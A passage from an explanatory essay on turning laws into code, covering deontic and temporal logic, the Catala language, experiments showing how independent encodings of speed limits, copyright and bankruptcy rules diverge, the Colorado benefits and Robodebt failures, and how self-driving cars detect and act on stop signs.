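2. Duties in the same situation add up. An owner with a dog must therefore have no dog, no fence, a fence and a sign.
3. Whatever follows logically from a duty is also a duty. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so the owner must do everything, including painting the cottage blue.

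Makinson and van der Torre's remedy is to keep as many norms as possible while their results stay consistent with the facts. Since there is a dog, this drops the first norm, and the second requires a fence and a sign. That tells the owner what to do now, but the result no longer includes the duty to have no dog, so a program that reports breaches must track that duty separately. Wiles thinks the formal machinery matters most for reasoning about violations, which the Wolfram implementation does not cover.

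Defeasible deontic logic can keep the broken duty in view if the coder splits the first regulation into two rules:

```
c1:       ⇒ [O] ¬dog
c2:       ⇒ [O] ¬fence
c3:  dog  ⇒ [O] fence
c4:  dog  ⇒ [O] sign
c3 > c2
```

If there is a dog, c3 defeats c2, so the owner must put up a fence, and c4 requires a sign on it. Nothing defeats c1, so the owner is still in breach for having the dog. A careless coder might instead treat the second regulation as an exception to the entire first regulation. The code would then permit dogs behind a fence with a sign on it, which the regulations do not allow.

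The notation also has a "reparation chain", written ⊙. For example, `[O] pay_for_parking ⊙ pay_penalty` means a driver must pay for parking, and a driver who doesn't must pay the penalty.

There are also traffic violations that the authorities would probably excuse. Sartor and Wyner, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish such violations from exceptions. A roadside camera reports that a car has passed a red light, but not why. A separate program, the validator, receives the car's account of the situation and decides whether to impose a penalty. If the car moved to let an emergency vehicle through, it is still a violation, but the validator can excuse it.

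This is closer to how the police treat human drivers than a long list of exceptions would be. But in the same framework, a car may choose to speed when the surrounding traffic is speeding, and it drives more cautiously as it loses penalty points. A manufacturer who built that into a real car would have decided in advance to break the law under certain conditions.

### Temporal logic and the stop line

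At a junction with a stop sign and a solid line, rule 171 of the Highway Code requires drivers to stop before crossing the line and then wait for a safe gap. *Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) models the Code's junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that translates into Prolog. In the paper's description of the stop-sign rule, the vehicle first stops and then queries the rules for permission to enter the junction. The order of events depends on when the vehicle makes the query.

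Temporal logic can put the order into the rule itself, because its formulas describe whole sequences of events. Sartor and colleagues mention earlier research that used linear temporal logic, a common version, to define safe overtaking distances. Two of its operators are enough for the stop line. G means "at every moment", and p W q means that p holds until q happens, or for ever if q never happens. A first attempt might be:

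G (near → (¬cross W stopped))

In words, whenever the car is near the line, it does not cross until it has stopped. But a moment after the car stops properly and moves off, it is still near the line and no longer stationary, so the formula applies again and requires another stop. The car could therefore cross lawfully only if it went from standing still to being over the line in a single step.

The duty should begin once, when the car enters the approach to the junction:

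G (enter → (¬cross W stopped))

Here `enter` is true only at the moment of entry. The car must then stop once before crossing. If it turns into a driveway before the junction, it never crosses, so it does not break the rule.

The developer still has to define `stopped`. If it means only that the speed is zero, a car that halts in a queue 40 metres before the line satisfies the duty to stop and can cross the line without stopping again when the queue clears. The definition therefore also needs a maximum distance behind the line, perhaps 2 metres, and the developer has to choose whether to measure it from the front bumper or the sensor.

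Zero speed is not simple to measure either. If the speed reading fluctuates slightly, it may never show exactly zero, and the car will wait at the line indefinitely. A sensor that counts the teeth of a ring turning with the wheel has the opposite fault: it reads zero whenever no tooth passes during the measuring interval, even if the car is creeping forward. A workable definition might be:

stopped = speed below 0.1 m/s throughout the last 0.5 s, and 0 ≤ distance to line ≤ 2 m

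A car could roll up to 5 centimetres during that half second and still count as stopped. Raising the threshold to 0.5 metres per second and accepting a single reading would allow the rolling stops that the rule is meant to prevent. Requiring three seconds would be stricter than the rule, which sets no minimum time. Both Highway Code models above assume that sensor readings are correct, so someone else has to make these choices.

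The second half of the rule needs its own formula, G (cross → safe_gap), and its own numbers. If the car takes 5 seconds to clear the junction and traffic approaches at 30 mph, or about 13.4 metres per second, the nearest vehicle must be at least 67 metres away. That distance leaves no margin, so the developer has to decide how much to add before the gap counts as safe.

Once someone has defined the terms, a computer can check the formulas against a recorded drive and find the exact moment of any breach. This works because both formulas forbid something. A duty to do something "eventually" is harder to check, because the car could still do it after the recording ends. If the law does not set a deadline for such a duty, the developer must add one.

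Basic temporal logic also has no priorities between rules. To let a police officer wave the car through, the developer has to write that exception into the formula or combine the formula with a defeasible logic.

### Catala: exceptions beside the statute

Catala is a programming language for laws that require calculations, such as those on taxes and benefits. The coder copies the statute into a file and writes the code for each provision directly beneath its text. According to *Catala*, a profile of the language by COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, a coder can handle exceptions by defining the same variable several times, each time with a condition, and specifying which definition takes precedence.

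Section 121 of the US tax code exempts up to $250,000 of the profit on the sale of a home and raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples who file jointly. In simplified Catala:

```
label base_limit
definition limit equals $250,000

exception base_limit
definition limit under condition
  qualifying_joint_return
consequence equals $500,000
```

A single seller who qualifies for the exemption owes tax on $150,000 of a $400,000 profit, and a qualifying couple owes none. In the full file, the first definition appears under the paragraph with the general limit and the second under the paragraph for couples, so a lawyer can compare each block with the text above it. If two exceptions of equal rank both apply and give different amounts, the program stops with an error instead of choosing one.

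The full section is much harder. Jonathan Protzenko, one of Catala's developers, told Communications of the ACM that the section has "like nine layers of exceptions", including provisions for military service and the death of a spouse. Protzenko and the law professor Sarah Lawsky spent hours on one fine point of a text that Lawsky teaches every year. They also found that the law does not specify how to round fractions of a cent.

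Dates cause a similar problem. One month after 31 January could be the last day of February or 1 March, and a benefit may depend on which. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) describes an addition to Catala that checks whether the choice can change a program's result. The coder then needs to look for legal authority only where it can.

### Use in French tax and benefits

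Catala's largest published test is French housing benefit. Merigoux (2022), the language's main developer, reports that the team collected 106 pages of legislation and regulations and wrote 7,000 lines of code. A lawyer and a programmer spent 50 hours coding together, and legal research and other programming took another 120 hours. The total was one and a half to two person-months, which is modest for a national benefit, although updating the code would add more. Because of the labour involved, Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025), in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs*, built a benchmark for language models that write Catala.

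The French state has tried Catala but does not appear to use it to run any benefit or tax yet. Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026) lists two proofs of concept, one with the family benefits fund CNAF and one with the tax authority DGFiP, and mentions no live service. Development continues, and code.gouv.fr, a French government index of public software, recorded a change to the code on 27 May 2026.

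According to *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, by Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, the French tax authority (DGFiP) already computes income tax with a program written in M, its own language, which dates from 1990. M has become hard to maintain, and programmers rely on workarounds to add recent tax changes. Researchers reconstructed M's exact behaviour and wrote a modern compiler for it. In 2022, Grimmelmann described them as working with the authority to move its system to the new compiler.

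Other French tools mostly give people estimates. The project behind Publicodes, a language that breaks a calculation into short, readable rules, reports several million simulations a month. Urssaf, which collects social security contributions, uses the language on its business advice site, and the government uses it in its online guide to the labour code. OpenFisca encodes taxes and benefits, and economists use it to estimate how a reform would change people's incomes. An error in one of these tools can mislead people, but it does not by itself change what they owe.

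### Guarantees and the choice of reading

All of these languages can return the same result whenever the facts are the same, and a developer can trace that result to particular rules. Catala's creators have also proved that the core steps of its compiler preserve the meaning of what the coder wrote. *CUTECat* (Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat, 2025) presents a tool that generated hundreds of thousands of test cases and covered every branch of the housing benefit program. Lawyers can use such cases to see what the code does in situations they would not have thought of.

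None of this shows that the coder read the law correctly. A proof about the compiler starts from the Catala program, so it cannot detect a misreading of the law in that program. Tests are limited too, because someone must already know the right answer to each case. COHUBICOL adds that coders usually lack the legal authority to settle what a provision means, and that the meaning may depend on court decisions and fundamental rights outside the file. Readers can easily forget this when the code is placed beside the statute, because the text on the page looks complete.

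Catala's own guide accepts part of this criticism. It makes lawyers responsible for bridging the gap between an ambiguous text and a definite program, and urges caution about automating anything other than taxes and social benefits.

Supporters of formal encoding reply that having to choose is itself useful. Sergot and colleagues argued that writing rules in logical form exposes unintended ambiguity even if nobody runs the program, a point the American lawyer Layman Allen had made in 1957. Home Office officials who had helped draft the Nationality Act said something similar when they saw the system in January 1984. The missing provision for abandoned children is a good example, because a drafter could have fixed it before the Act passed.

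The argument is strongest when the people who write the law notice an ambiguity in time to fix it. A developer who finds one years later can only pick a reading, and the public will not learn of that choice unless the developer publishes the code or a record of the decision. Some vagueness is also deliberate. Legislators may choose a phrase such as "good character" so that officials can judge each case, and replacing it with a fixed test would change the law.

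However, developers using a formal language do not always have to resolve an ambiguity. The British Nationality Act program could leave "good character" as a condition in its answer, and Grimmelmann describes a newer language, s(LAW), that gives several answers depending on how someone resolves the ambiguity. A benefits office can pass those answers to a caseworker, but the developers of a self-driving car must resolve the ambiguity before the car sets off, because it has to act when it reaches a junction.

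## How developers' versions of the same law differ and fail

A formal language lets a developer trace each result to a rule, but two developers may still encode the same provision as different rules. A vague or incomplete law can have several acceptable encodings, so a difference does not prove that either developer is wrong. Some experiments therefore measure how far independent versions diverge, while others count how often a version contradicts a settled point of law.

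### One speed limit, 52 programs

Programs written to enforce the same speed limits can issue very different numbers of tickets, even though each program only has to compare a car's speed with the limit. In an experiment presented in 2013, Lisa Shay, Gregory Conti and two colleagues gave 52 programmers a record of a car's speed during an hour-long commute and the speed limits along the route. Each programmer, working alone, wrote a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics, reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

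The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the American military academy, and had two weeks for the task, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). One of three groups had to implement "the letter of the law", another had to implement its intent, and the third followed a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

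An example shows how the counts can differ so much. Suppose a car drives through a 30 mph zone and a sensor records its speed once per second as 29, 31, 32, 30, 29, 31, 36, 37, 31 and 29 mph.

| What the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 30 mph | 6 |
| Every unbroken run of readings above 30 mph | 2 |
| Every unbroken run above 35 mph | 1 |
| Every unbroken run above 40 mph | 0 |

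If the sensor took ten readings per second instead of one, the first program would issue about 60 tickets for the same ten seconds of driving. The driver's punishment would then depend on a sensor setting. Police officers rarely face this problem, because a speed gun usually gives them one reading per car. Ars Technica notes that officers also tend to ignore the first 5 to 10 mph over the limit, and this tolerance is roughly the difference between the last two rows and the others.

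During the recorded commute, the car went over the speed limit on hills even with its cruise control set exactly at the limit. A program without any tolerance would therefore ticket a driver who had taken reasonable care.

Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers afterwards asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could write in a secret exception for herself.

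The programmers disagreed less than the range of results suggests, because the three groups had different instructions. A program that follows the letter of the law should issue more tickets than one that follows its intent. The two extremes also don't show what a typical program did. Still, the letter of the law does not specify whether ten consecutive readings make one offence or ten, so even programmers with identical instructions had to decide that for themselves. The researchers concluded that a legislature or enforcement agency should write the specification and test the software.

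### Three encodings of Australian copyright law

Witt and colleagues tested three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on encoding legislation. In late 2020, each spent up to seven and a half hours a week for two weeks encoding parts of Australia's Copyright Act in Turnip, a programming language that implements defeasible deontic logic.

In the first week they encoded four exceptions to copyright infringement: research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting. They could not communicate with one another. They began the second week by agreeing on a list of basic terms in a two-hour meeting. They then worked separately on different provisions, which define what copyright covers and what infringes it.

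A basic term here is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the work is a computer program". The researchers measured the similarity of two coders' terms as:

similarity = number of shared terms / average number of terms per coder

In the first week, for example, one pair wrote 60 and 47 terms and had a similarity score of 11.54%, or about six terms in common. Another pair shared about one term, and the last pair shared none. The researchers calculated the similarity of whole rules in the same way, then cleaned the code and measured everything again.

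| Average similarity | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Terms as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Whole rules as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Whole rules after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The researchers cleaned the code mostly by standardising names. They put terms into the present tense, removed words such as "the", made capitalisation consistent and repaired rules that would not run. This raised the first week's similarity from about 4% to about 40%, so much of the original gap came from how the coders named things rather than how they read the Act.

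The improvement in the second week is harder to interpret. The coders were working from an agreed list, so they were almost bound to share more terms. They were also encoding different provisions. Witt and colleagues argue that this rules out growing familiarity with the text as a simple explanation, but the second set may just have been easier to encode in the same way. With only three coders, the experiment cannot separate these effects, and the researchers warn against generalising from it.

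Even after the meeting and the cleaning, fewer than two in five rules matched. Some mismatches were harmless. For instance, a coder can write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or two, and the program gives the same answers either way. The measure counts the two versions as different because it compares their text, not their results.

Other mismatches could change a result. Under one provision, the owner of copyright in a literary work "other than a computer program" has an exclusive right to make certain commercial rental arrangements. In simplified form, two of the coders wrote:

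```
Coder 1:  work, ¬computer_program  ⇒ rental_right

Coder 2:  work                     ⇒ rental_right
          computer_program         ⇒ ¬rental_right   (takes priority)
```

The researchers considered both versions technically sound. The versions give the same answer when the facts state whether the work is a computer program, but different answers when the facts don't. Defeasible logic normally requires proof of a negative condition, so without that proof Coder 1's rule does not apply and the owner gets no rental right. Coder 2's general rule applies by default, so the owner gets the right.

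The coders also treated the exception for "research or study" differently. One used a single term for both activities, while another used eight terms that separated research from study and teaching from lecturing. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the single term risked departing from the courts' reading.

The same exception lists five matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider when judging whether a use is fair. One coder entered them as plain statements instead of duties. In the published code for this list, only one of the three coders included how substantial the copied part was. A program built from either of the other two extracts would not consider how much of a book someone had copied.

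### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy provision

Researchers need a provision with a settled answer to find out how often developers get the law wrong. For *Code-ifying the Law* (2024), Escher, Bilik and colleagues chose part of the United States Bankruptcy Code. They asked 15 teams to build a web tool that would question people about their debts and predict whether the provision applied to them.

Five of the teams were computer scientists working alone, four were pairs of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The computer scientists were advanced students or recent graduates with industry experience. The teams could search the internet and had up to five hours, but all finished sooner.

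The provision lists debts that a person still owes after bankruptcy. The excerpt covered debts from fraud and similar wrongdoing, domestic support such as child maintenance, and certain educational debts. The last category has an exception if repayment would cause "undue hardship". Courts all agree that each debt must be considered separately, so a correct tool had to advise on every kind of debt a user had.

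Only two of the 15 tools did this. A pair of computer scientists built one, and a computer scientist and a law student built the other. A typical faulty structure, in simplified form, was:

```
if has_fraud_debt:
    advise("You will still owe this debt.")
elif has_child_support_debt:
    advise("You will still owe this debt.")
elif has_student_loan:
    ask_about_undue_hardship()
```

Here `elif` means "otherwise, if", so the program stops at the first debt it finds. Someone who owes both child support and a student loan is told only about the child support. Replacing each `elif` with `if` would fix this. The program also doesn't check for hardship, although a court might have cancelled the loan on that ground.

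Some teams misread the provision before they wrote any code. Several thought that people who owed money for fraud could escape the debt by taking out a student loan. One participant said this "doesn't seem right" but accepted it because the text seemed to say so. Others concluded that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy.

The computer scientists generally thought the task was simple and that the statute's text contained everything they needed. They spent a median of about 7 minutes researching the law online, compared with about 31 minutes for the law students. They also searched for single words without mentioning bankruptcy. One looked up "dependents" and found tax guidance, although bankruptcy law defines the word differently.

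Legal scholars often advise governments to automate only clear laws with predictable results. The relationship between the three kinds of debt is about as clear as a legal rule can be, yet 13 of 15 teams got it wrong. However, the teams were small, worked for a few hours, and did not have to write formal tests. Escher and colleagues compare these conditions to those of nonprofits and hackathons, and caution against applying the results to companies that refine a product over many years, such as tax software makers.

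### How the teams handled "undue hardship"

The statute does not define undue hardship. Most American courts apply the Brunner test, which requires debtors to prove that:

- they could not maintain a "minimal" standard of living if they had to repay
- this is likely to continue for much of the repayment period
- they have made good-faith efforts to repay.

Other courts use a more lenient test that weighs all the circumstances. The court's location usually determines which test applies, and the judge still has to decide whether a particular debtor meets it.

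None of the nine teams without a law student recognised "undue hardship" as legally ambiguous. Six repeated the phrase to users and let them decide whether it applied. The British Nationality Act program treated "good character" in a similar way, but here the person who must decide is a debtor who may have no legal help. Two teams copied a definition from disability law that concerns employers. The remaining team left out the exception, so its tool told everyone with educational debts that bankruptcy could not cancel them. Participants in three trials had come across the Brunner test in their research, but none used it.

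All six law students saw the ambiguity. One refused to code the phrase and had the tool send student debtors to a lawyer. The other five rewrote the courts' tests to make them easier to code, which also made them stricter. Many replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, which was about $30,000 a year for a household of four. A family of four earning $31,000 a year would fail that test, although courts have cancelled loans for people above the poverty line.

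One team asked users whether they would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities". Judges have been more generous, allowing debtors a little recreation, such as watching television or keeping a pet.

The teams with law students knew more about the law but still gave debtors worse terms than a court would. Escher and colleagues suggest that coding a vague standard may tend to make it harsher, because a strict cut-off is easier to program than a judge's discretion. But a developer could equally choose a cut-off that is too generous, and results from six teams for one phrase cannot show which error is more common.

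### Why adding a lawyer did not help

Several law students explained the provision's structure correctly, but their teams still built faulty tools. The recordings show that this knowledge got lost because the law students interpreted the statute, the computer scientists wrote the code, and neither wanted to interfere with the other's work. When spoken instructions caused confusion, most teams turned to a written outline, and one used a flowchart.

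Many of these documents had gaps. Some outlines did not specify whether the tool should continue or stop after a "yes", and several law students did not explain how to handle people with more than one kind of debt. The flowchart ended as soon as a user reported a fraud debt, so even a tool that followed it exactly would have failed.

The computer scientists nevertheless treated the documents as final. When one law student pointed out that the tool had skipped a question, the programmer replied that any problem must be in the written questions, and the team changed nothing.

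In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. One team found an error during a test, but it did not reappear when the programmer tried slightly different inputs. The programmer declared the tool worked, and the law student accepted this.

In the mixed team that succeeded, the law student read passages from court decisions aloud, and the programmer asked questions that improved the design. The law student also asked what each program file did and eventually wrote the instructions as pseudocode, an informal outline in the style of a program.

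The successful pair of computer scientists at first disagreed about the provision. One of them looked up the citation, found an explanation from the National Consumer Law Center and persuaded the other that each debt should be treated separately.

One of the six mixed teams succeeded, as did one of the nine others. These numbers are too small to establish whether lawyers reduce errors, but they show that putting a lawyer on the team is not enough if the lawyer never checks what the program does.

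The participants did not notice the faults in their tools. Of the 19 computer scientists, 15 would have let court clerks record their tool's output as the official outcome of a case. None of the six law students agreed to this, though four would have put their tool on a public advice website. Only two of the computer scientists had discussed the law at length with their partners, and both refused to let their tools decide cases.

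### A lower error rate in a later study

In *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* (2025), Cristani, Governatori and colleagues report much better results. They taught 30 people, 23 of them lawyers or legal scholars, the basics of defeasible deontic logic and asked them to encode Italian law. Fourteen completed the first exercise accurately and went on to encode seven texts from the criminal and private codes, along with invented cases to test them. The average error rate was 6%, and participants corrected most errors almost immediately. Encoding took about four seconds per character, or roughly two hours per page.

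The researchers conclude that legal coding is reliable, but they tested it under favourable conditions. More than half of the original participants had dropped out before the main stage because they could not code accurately. Those who remained exchanged and corrected code before the tests. The same people encoded both the laws and the test cases, and the researchers acknowledge that separate groups would probably have made more errors.

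Such tests can leave a legal judgement unchecked, as a worked example that was not part of the experiment shows. A man buys arsenic and poisons the brother who has abused him for years. The coder wrote a rule under which these facts amount to premeditation, and the program concluded that the man must go to prison for life. A court would have to decide whether he acted with premeditation, but when the coder supplies that answer in the test case, the program can pass without anyone having checked it.

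Second, the basic penalty for homicide is "no less than twenty-one years", but the published code sets imprisonment equal to 21 years, turning the minimum sentence into a fixed one.

The study did not compare the participants' rules with one another, so it does not replicate the speed limit or copyright experiments. It is more comparable to the bankruptcy experiment. Comparing the two suggests that selecting and training coders, and giving them time to correct one another, may prevent many errors, although the two studies used different laws and counted errors differently.

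### Colorado's benefits system

Faulty legal software has also reached the public. Escher and colleagues cite an example from a 2008 article by the law professor Danielle Citron about the Colorado Benefits Management System, which asked applicants for food assistance whether they were "beggars". That word did not appear in any legal text or in the state's supplementary administrative materials.

The Colorado software contained a question that no provision required, so no reading of the law could justify it. In the experiments, by contrast, the copyright coders disagreed about how to express a provision, and most of the bankruptcy teams misread one.

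A lawyer who checks the code against the statute section by section could find every section correctly encoded and still miss the extra question. To catch it, the lawyer has to start from the code and look for the legal source of each line. Catala's layout would help, because a block of code without a provision above it stands out.

Applicants and caseworkers are even less likely to notice, since the invented question looks the same on screen as a lawful one. Testing could catch some of these errors, but Escher and colleagues also cite Citron's finding that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to lower their bids.

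### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for an automated system that the Australian government used to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The system matched people's welfare records with other data about their income. Its central fault was that it spread a person's annual income evenly across the year, although benefits depended on what the person earned each fortnight.

For example, a simplified benefit might pay $500 a fortnight. Claimants can earn $100 a fortnight without losing anything, and each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents. Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, has no income for 13 fortnights, and correctly receives 13 × $500 = $6,500.

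Mia's annual income is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000. Divided by the 26 fortnights in a year, this gives an average of $1,000. The program assumes that she earned this amount in every fortnight, including those when she had no job:

reduction = 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450 a fortnight

false debt = 13 × $450 = $5,850

The program calculates that Mia must repay 90% of her benefit, although she owes nothing. The arithmetic is correct, but the debt is false because the program counts $1,000 in pay for each of 13 fortnights when she had none.

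Averaging income causes no error for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, so a test using only steady earners would have found no problem. The false debts fall on people who work irregularly or for only part of the year, who are also the people most likely to need a benefit for a few months.

The real system raised hundreds of thousands of incorrect debts, according to Witt and colleagues, and led to a class action settlement of more than A$1.8 billion. Justice Bernard Murphy, who heard the case, called the scheme a "massive failure in public administration".

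Witt and colleagues describe Robodebt's legal errors as "inadvertently encoded", but Escher and colleagues cite research suggesting that the system's developers chose an efficient, money-saving design over standards that lawyers and state officials had presented. Later assessments linked the design to a wish to be "tough on welfare", an attitude that may also have contributed to hurried development and a lack of testing.

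The two accounts are partly compatible, since somebody can choose a method on purpose without realising that it is unlawful. But the decision to average annual income by dividing it by 26 must have been deliberate.

One way to tell a coding mistake from an unlawful policy is to ask whether the error would remain if the programmer had followed the instructions perfectly. Colorado's question about beggars would not have appeared if programmers had coded the statute and regulations correctly. But perfect code would still charge Mia $5,850 if the instructions were to average annual income. A review that compared the Robodebt software with its specification would have approved it, but the specification conflicted with the law because an annual average cannot show that someone earned too much in any particular fortnight.

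Developers sometimes change a legal rule without misunderstanding it or being told by an official to change it. The bankruptcy teams that used the poverty line knew the courts' test but replaced it because a fixed number was easier to code. Their tools would have applied a new, harsher policy.

### One reading applied to every case

In each of these examples, somebody fixed the meaning of the law before any case arose, and the program then applied that reading to everyone. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), a later article by the four researchers behind the speed limit experiment, acknowledges that this consistency can reduce bias and the abuse of discretion. A program that correctly encodes a benefit rule will apply it equally to people whom a prejudiced official might treat differently.

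Each of the 52 speeding programs would treat every driver alike, but the same drive could bring no tickets under one program and hundreds under another. Two towns that bought different software could therefore enforce different laws, even though neither council voted for the difference.

A program also repeats its error in every similar case. If 10,000 people had the same work history as Mia, and caseworkers checking their payslips made a mistake in 2% of cases, 200 people would receive a false debt. The averaging program would send one to all 10,000. Because the caseworkers' mistakes would vary, a colleague might spot one by comparing two similar files, but comparing the program's results wouldn't expose the error because they would all be the same.

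A person can also change their reading of a law when a case makes it look absurd. For example, the participant who doubted that a student loan could wipe out a fraud debt could have looked further. A caseworker with Mia's payslips would see that they stop halfway through the year. The averaging program uses only her annual total, which would be the same if she had worked all year at half the pay.

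## How a vehicle recognises a stop sign

The Robodebt software received a person's income as a figure in a database, whereas a car approaching a junction has to derive its facts from camera images. In the International Transport Forum's simplified account, the car brakes once a probability passes a threshold. This account leaves out several steps, and engineers make choices with legal consequences at most of them.

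### From pixels to probabilities

A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, about 6.2 million numbers. Programmers call this array of numbers a tensor. The model has to find regions of it that might contain a sign (detection) and identify what each one shows (classification). *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes two common designs. One-stage models do both jobs in a single pass and are fast, while two-stage models do them one after the other and are known for accuracy.

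The model learns from images that people have labelled. During training, software compares the model's output with each label and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the right label gets a higher probability next time. On the road, the model gives each region a score for every class it knows, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of class i = e^(score i) / sum of e^(score) over all classes

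For one region, the results might be:

| Class | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 6 | 403.4 | 93.0% |
| Give way | 3 | 20.1 | 4.6% |
| Speed limit | 2 | 7.4 | 1.7% |
| No sign | 1 | 2.7 | 0.6% |

The probabilities always add up to 100%, apart from rounding, even if the region shows something absent from the model's training data. If the model is well calibrated, about 930 of every 1,000 regions it scores at 93% should contain stop signs. Trained models are often overconfident, so developers have to check the calibration on images with known answers and correct the scores if necessary.

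### The threshold as a choice about legal risk

A threshold of 50% makes sense only if missing a stop sign is exactly as bad as stopping needlessly. Suppose instead that missing one is 100 times as bad. Let p be the probability that a stop sign is present, and let the harm of a needless stop be 1.

- If the car stops, the stop is needless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is 1 − p.
- If the car drives on, it misses a sign with probability p, so the expected cost is 100p.

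Stopping has the lower expected loss when 1 − p < 100p, or 1 < 101p, so the car should stop whenever p is greater than 1/101, or about 1%. In general, the threshold is the loss from a needless stop divided by the sum of the two losses.

| A missed sign costs | Stop when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| The same as a needless stop | 50% |
| 10 times as much | 9.1% |
| 100 times as much | 1.0% |
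| 1,000 times as much | 0.1% |

If the threshold is 1% and a car passes 1,000 roadside objects that its model correctly scores at 2%, it will stop for all of them, although only 20 are stop signs. The 980 needless stops carry a total penalty of 980, while driving past the 20 signs would have carried a penalty of 2,000. Stopping therefore has the lower penalty, but the drivers behind might object to so many needless stops.

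Traffic law requires drivers to stop at the sign but does not specify how to weigh missing a sign against stopping unnecessarily. Whoever picks the ratio of 100 to 1 therefore decides how often the car will break the law to avoid unnecessary stops. The car can delay deciding whether to stop by slowing down and waiting for a clearer image, but only until the last point at which it can still brake in time.

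Security advice can conflict with the cost calculation. The International Transport Forum relays a recommendation that systems should not release low-confidence predictions or use them in decisions, because attackers can learn from them how the model works. A car that ignored every prediction below 50% would drive past many signs for which the cost calculation favours stopping. Developers can hide low-confidence predictions from outsiders and still use them for braking, but that follows only the first part of the recommendation.

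Some developers deliberately accept missed signs to make detections more reliable. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) describes a research system that takes this approach to reading speed limits at roadworks. In ten clips totalling about 35 minutes of driving, it recognised 21 signs, missed 18 and raised one false alarm. It still caught at least one sign in nine of the clips, because speed limit signs tend to be repeated along a road. Drivers usually see only one stop sign at a junction, so missing signs at the same rate would be much more dangerous there.

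### Many frames of the same sign

A car's camera captures many images of a sign as the car approaches it. Suppose the car first detects a stop sign from 50 metres away while driving at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second). If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 30 metres to stop, which leaves 20 metres, or 1.5 seconds, to recognise the sign. At 30 frames per second, the camera captures about 45 images in that time.

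A model that misses a stop sign in one frame is more likely to miss it in the next, because consecutive frames show almost the same picture. If a branch hides the sign in the first frame, it probably still hides it a thirtieth of a second later. Even if one detection is enough, the vehicle is therefore more likely to miss the sign altogether than it would be if the errors were independent. With independent errors, a model that misses the sign in 5% of frames would have a 0.05¹⁰ chance of missing it in ten frames in a row, or about one in ten trillion.

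Suppose that branches or dirt make 4% of signs unreadable in every frame, and that the model misses each readable sign in about 1% of frames. The average miss rate per frame is still about 5%. After ten frames, however, the car has missed 4% of the signs, because the extra frames helped only with the readable ones. A test that reports only the average miss rate per frame cannot distinguish the two situations.

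Software that tracks a sign across frames has to combine the results from each frame. If it accepts a sign after one detection, false alarms accumulate: with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each frame and independent errors, the chance of at least one in ten frames is 9.6%. Requiring several detections reduces false alarms but causes the software to miss more signs.

Wang and colleagues found that some commercial cars store a detected sign after it disappears from view. They showed a sign to four stationary cars for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the cars past the spot. Three of the cars had stored the sign and its location and responded as if it were still there. The fourth, which they tested only with stop signs, did not store the sign. Storing detections helps when a lorry blocks a sign from view, but it also means that a single false detection can last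 until the car has passed the place.

### Which road the sign governs

Next, the software must determine whether the sign applies to the car. It can estimate the sign's position from its apparent size and its movement across successive images, then compare that position with the lanes. This is difficult where two roads meet at a sharp angle, because a stop sign for the side road may also face drivers on the main road. A car on the main road that obeys the sign will stop unexpectedly in moving traffic.

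Legal definitions do not always help a vehicle determine which signs apply to it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets technical rules for speed limit systems, counts a sign as applicable if it applies to at least one lane of the vehicle's carriageway. A car in the left lane still has to determine whether a sign for the right lane applies to it. The regulation states that some junctions and merging roads are hard for these systems to interpret, and encourages governments to put up more signs there.

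A stored map gives the vehicle a second source of evidence. If the map shows a stop sign at a junction, a faint match in the camera image may be enough for the car to stop, though it may not be on an open road. The map and the camera can also conflict. For speed limits, the Commission's regulation gives a real sign showing a number precedence over any other information in the vehicle, which makes sense because roadworks can change a limit overnight.

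However, that precedence helps only if the camera reads the sign. *Når bilens ISA-system viser feil, hva kan det skyldes?* (2022), a Norwegian information sheet from transport.no, explains that glare and flicker from LED signs with changeable speed limits can stop the camera from reading them, so the car takes the limit from its map. The map normally holds only one limit for each place, and the driver sees that limit displayed as if it were as certain as any other.

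### Signs that cars misread

The International Organization for Standardization's committee ISO/TC 204 lists many of the problems with physical signs in *Management of Electronic Surface Transport Regulations (METR) Vision* (2021). Signs fade or get damaged, and weather, vehicles and pedestrians hide them. Some do not follow any standard, and the position of signs varies, especially around roadworks. The committee had a reason to emphasise these problems, because it argues that authorities should publish traffic rules as data, but road tests confirm several of them.

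In the roadworks experiment, the system missed signs mainly in night-time rain and heavy fog. It also encountered seven temporary message boards. It read the correct limit from the three that the camera captured clearly, but could not reliably read the other four, which were blurred or only partly visible. Rain and low light caused most of the blurring, so several misses probably shared a cause.

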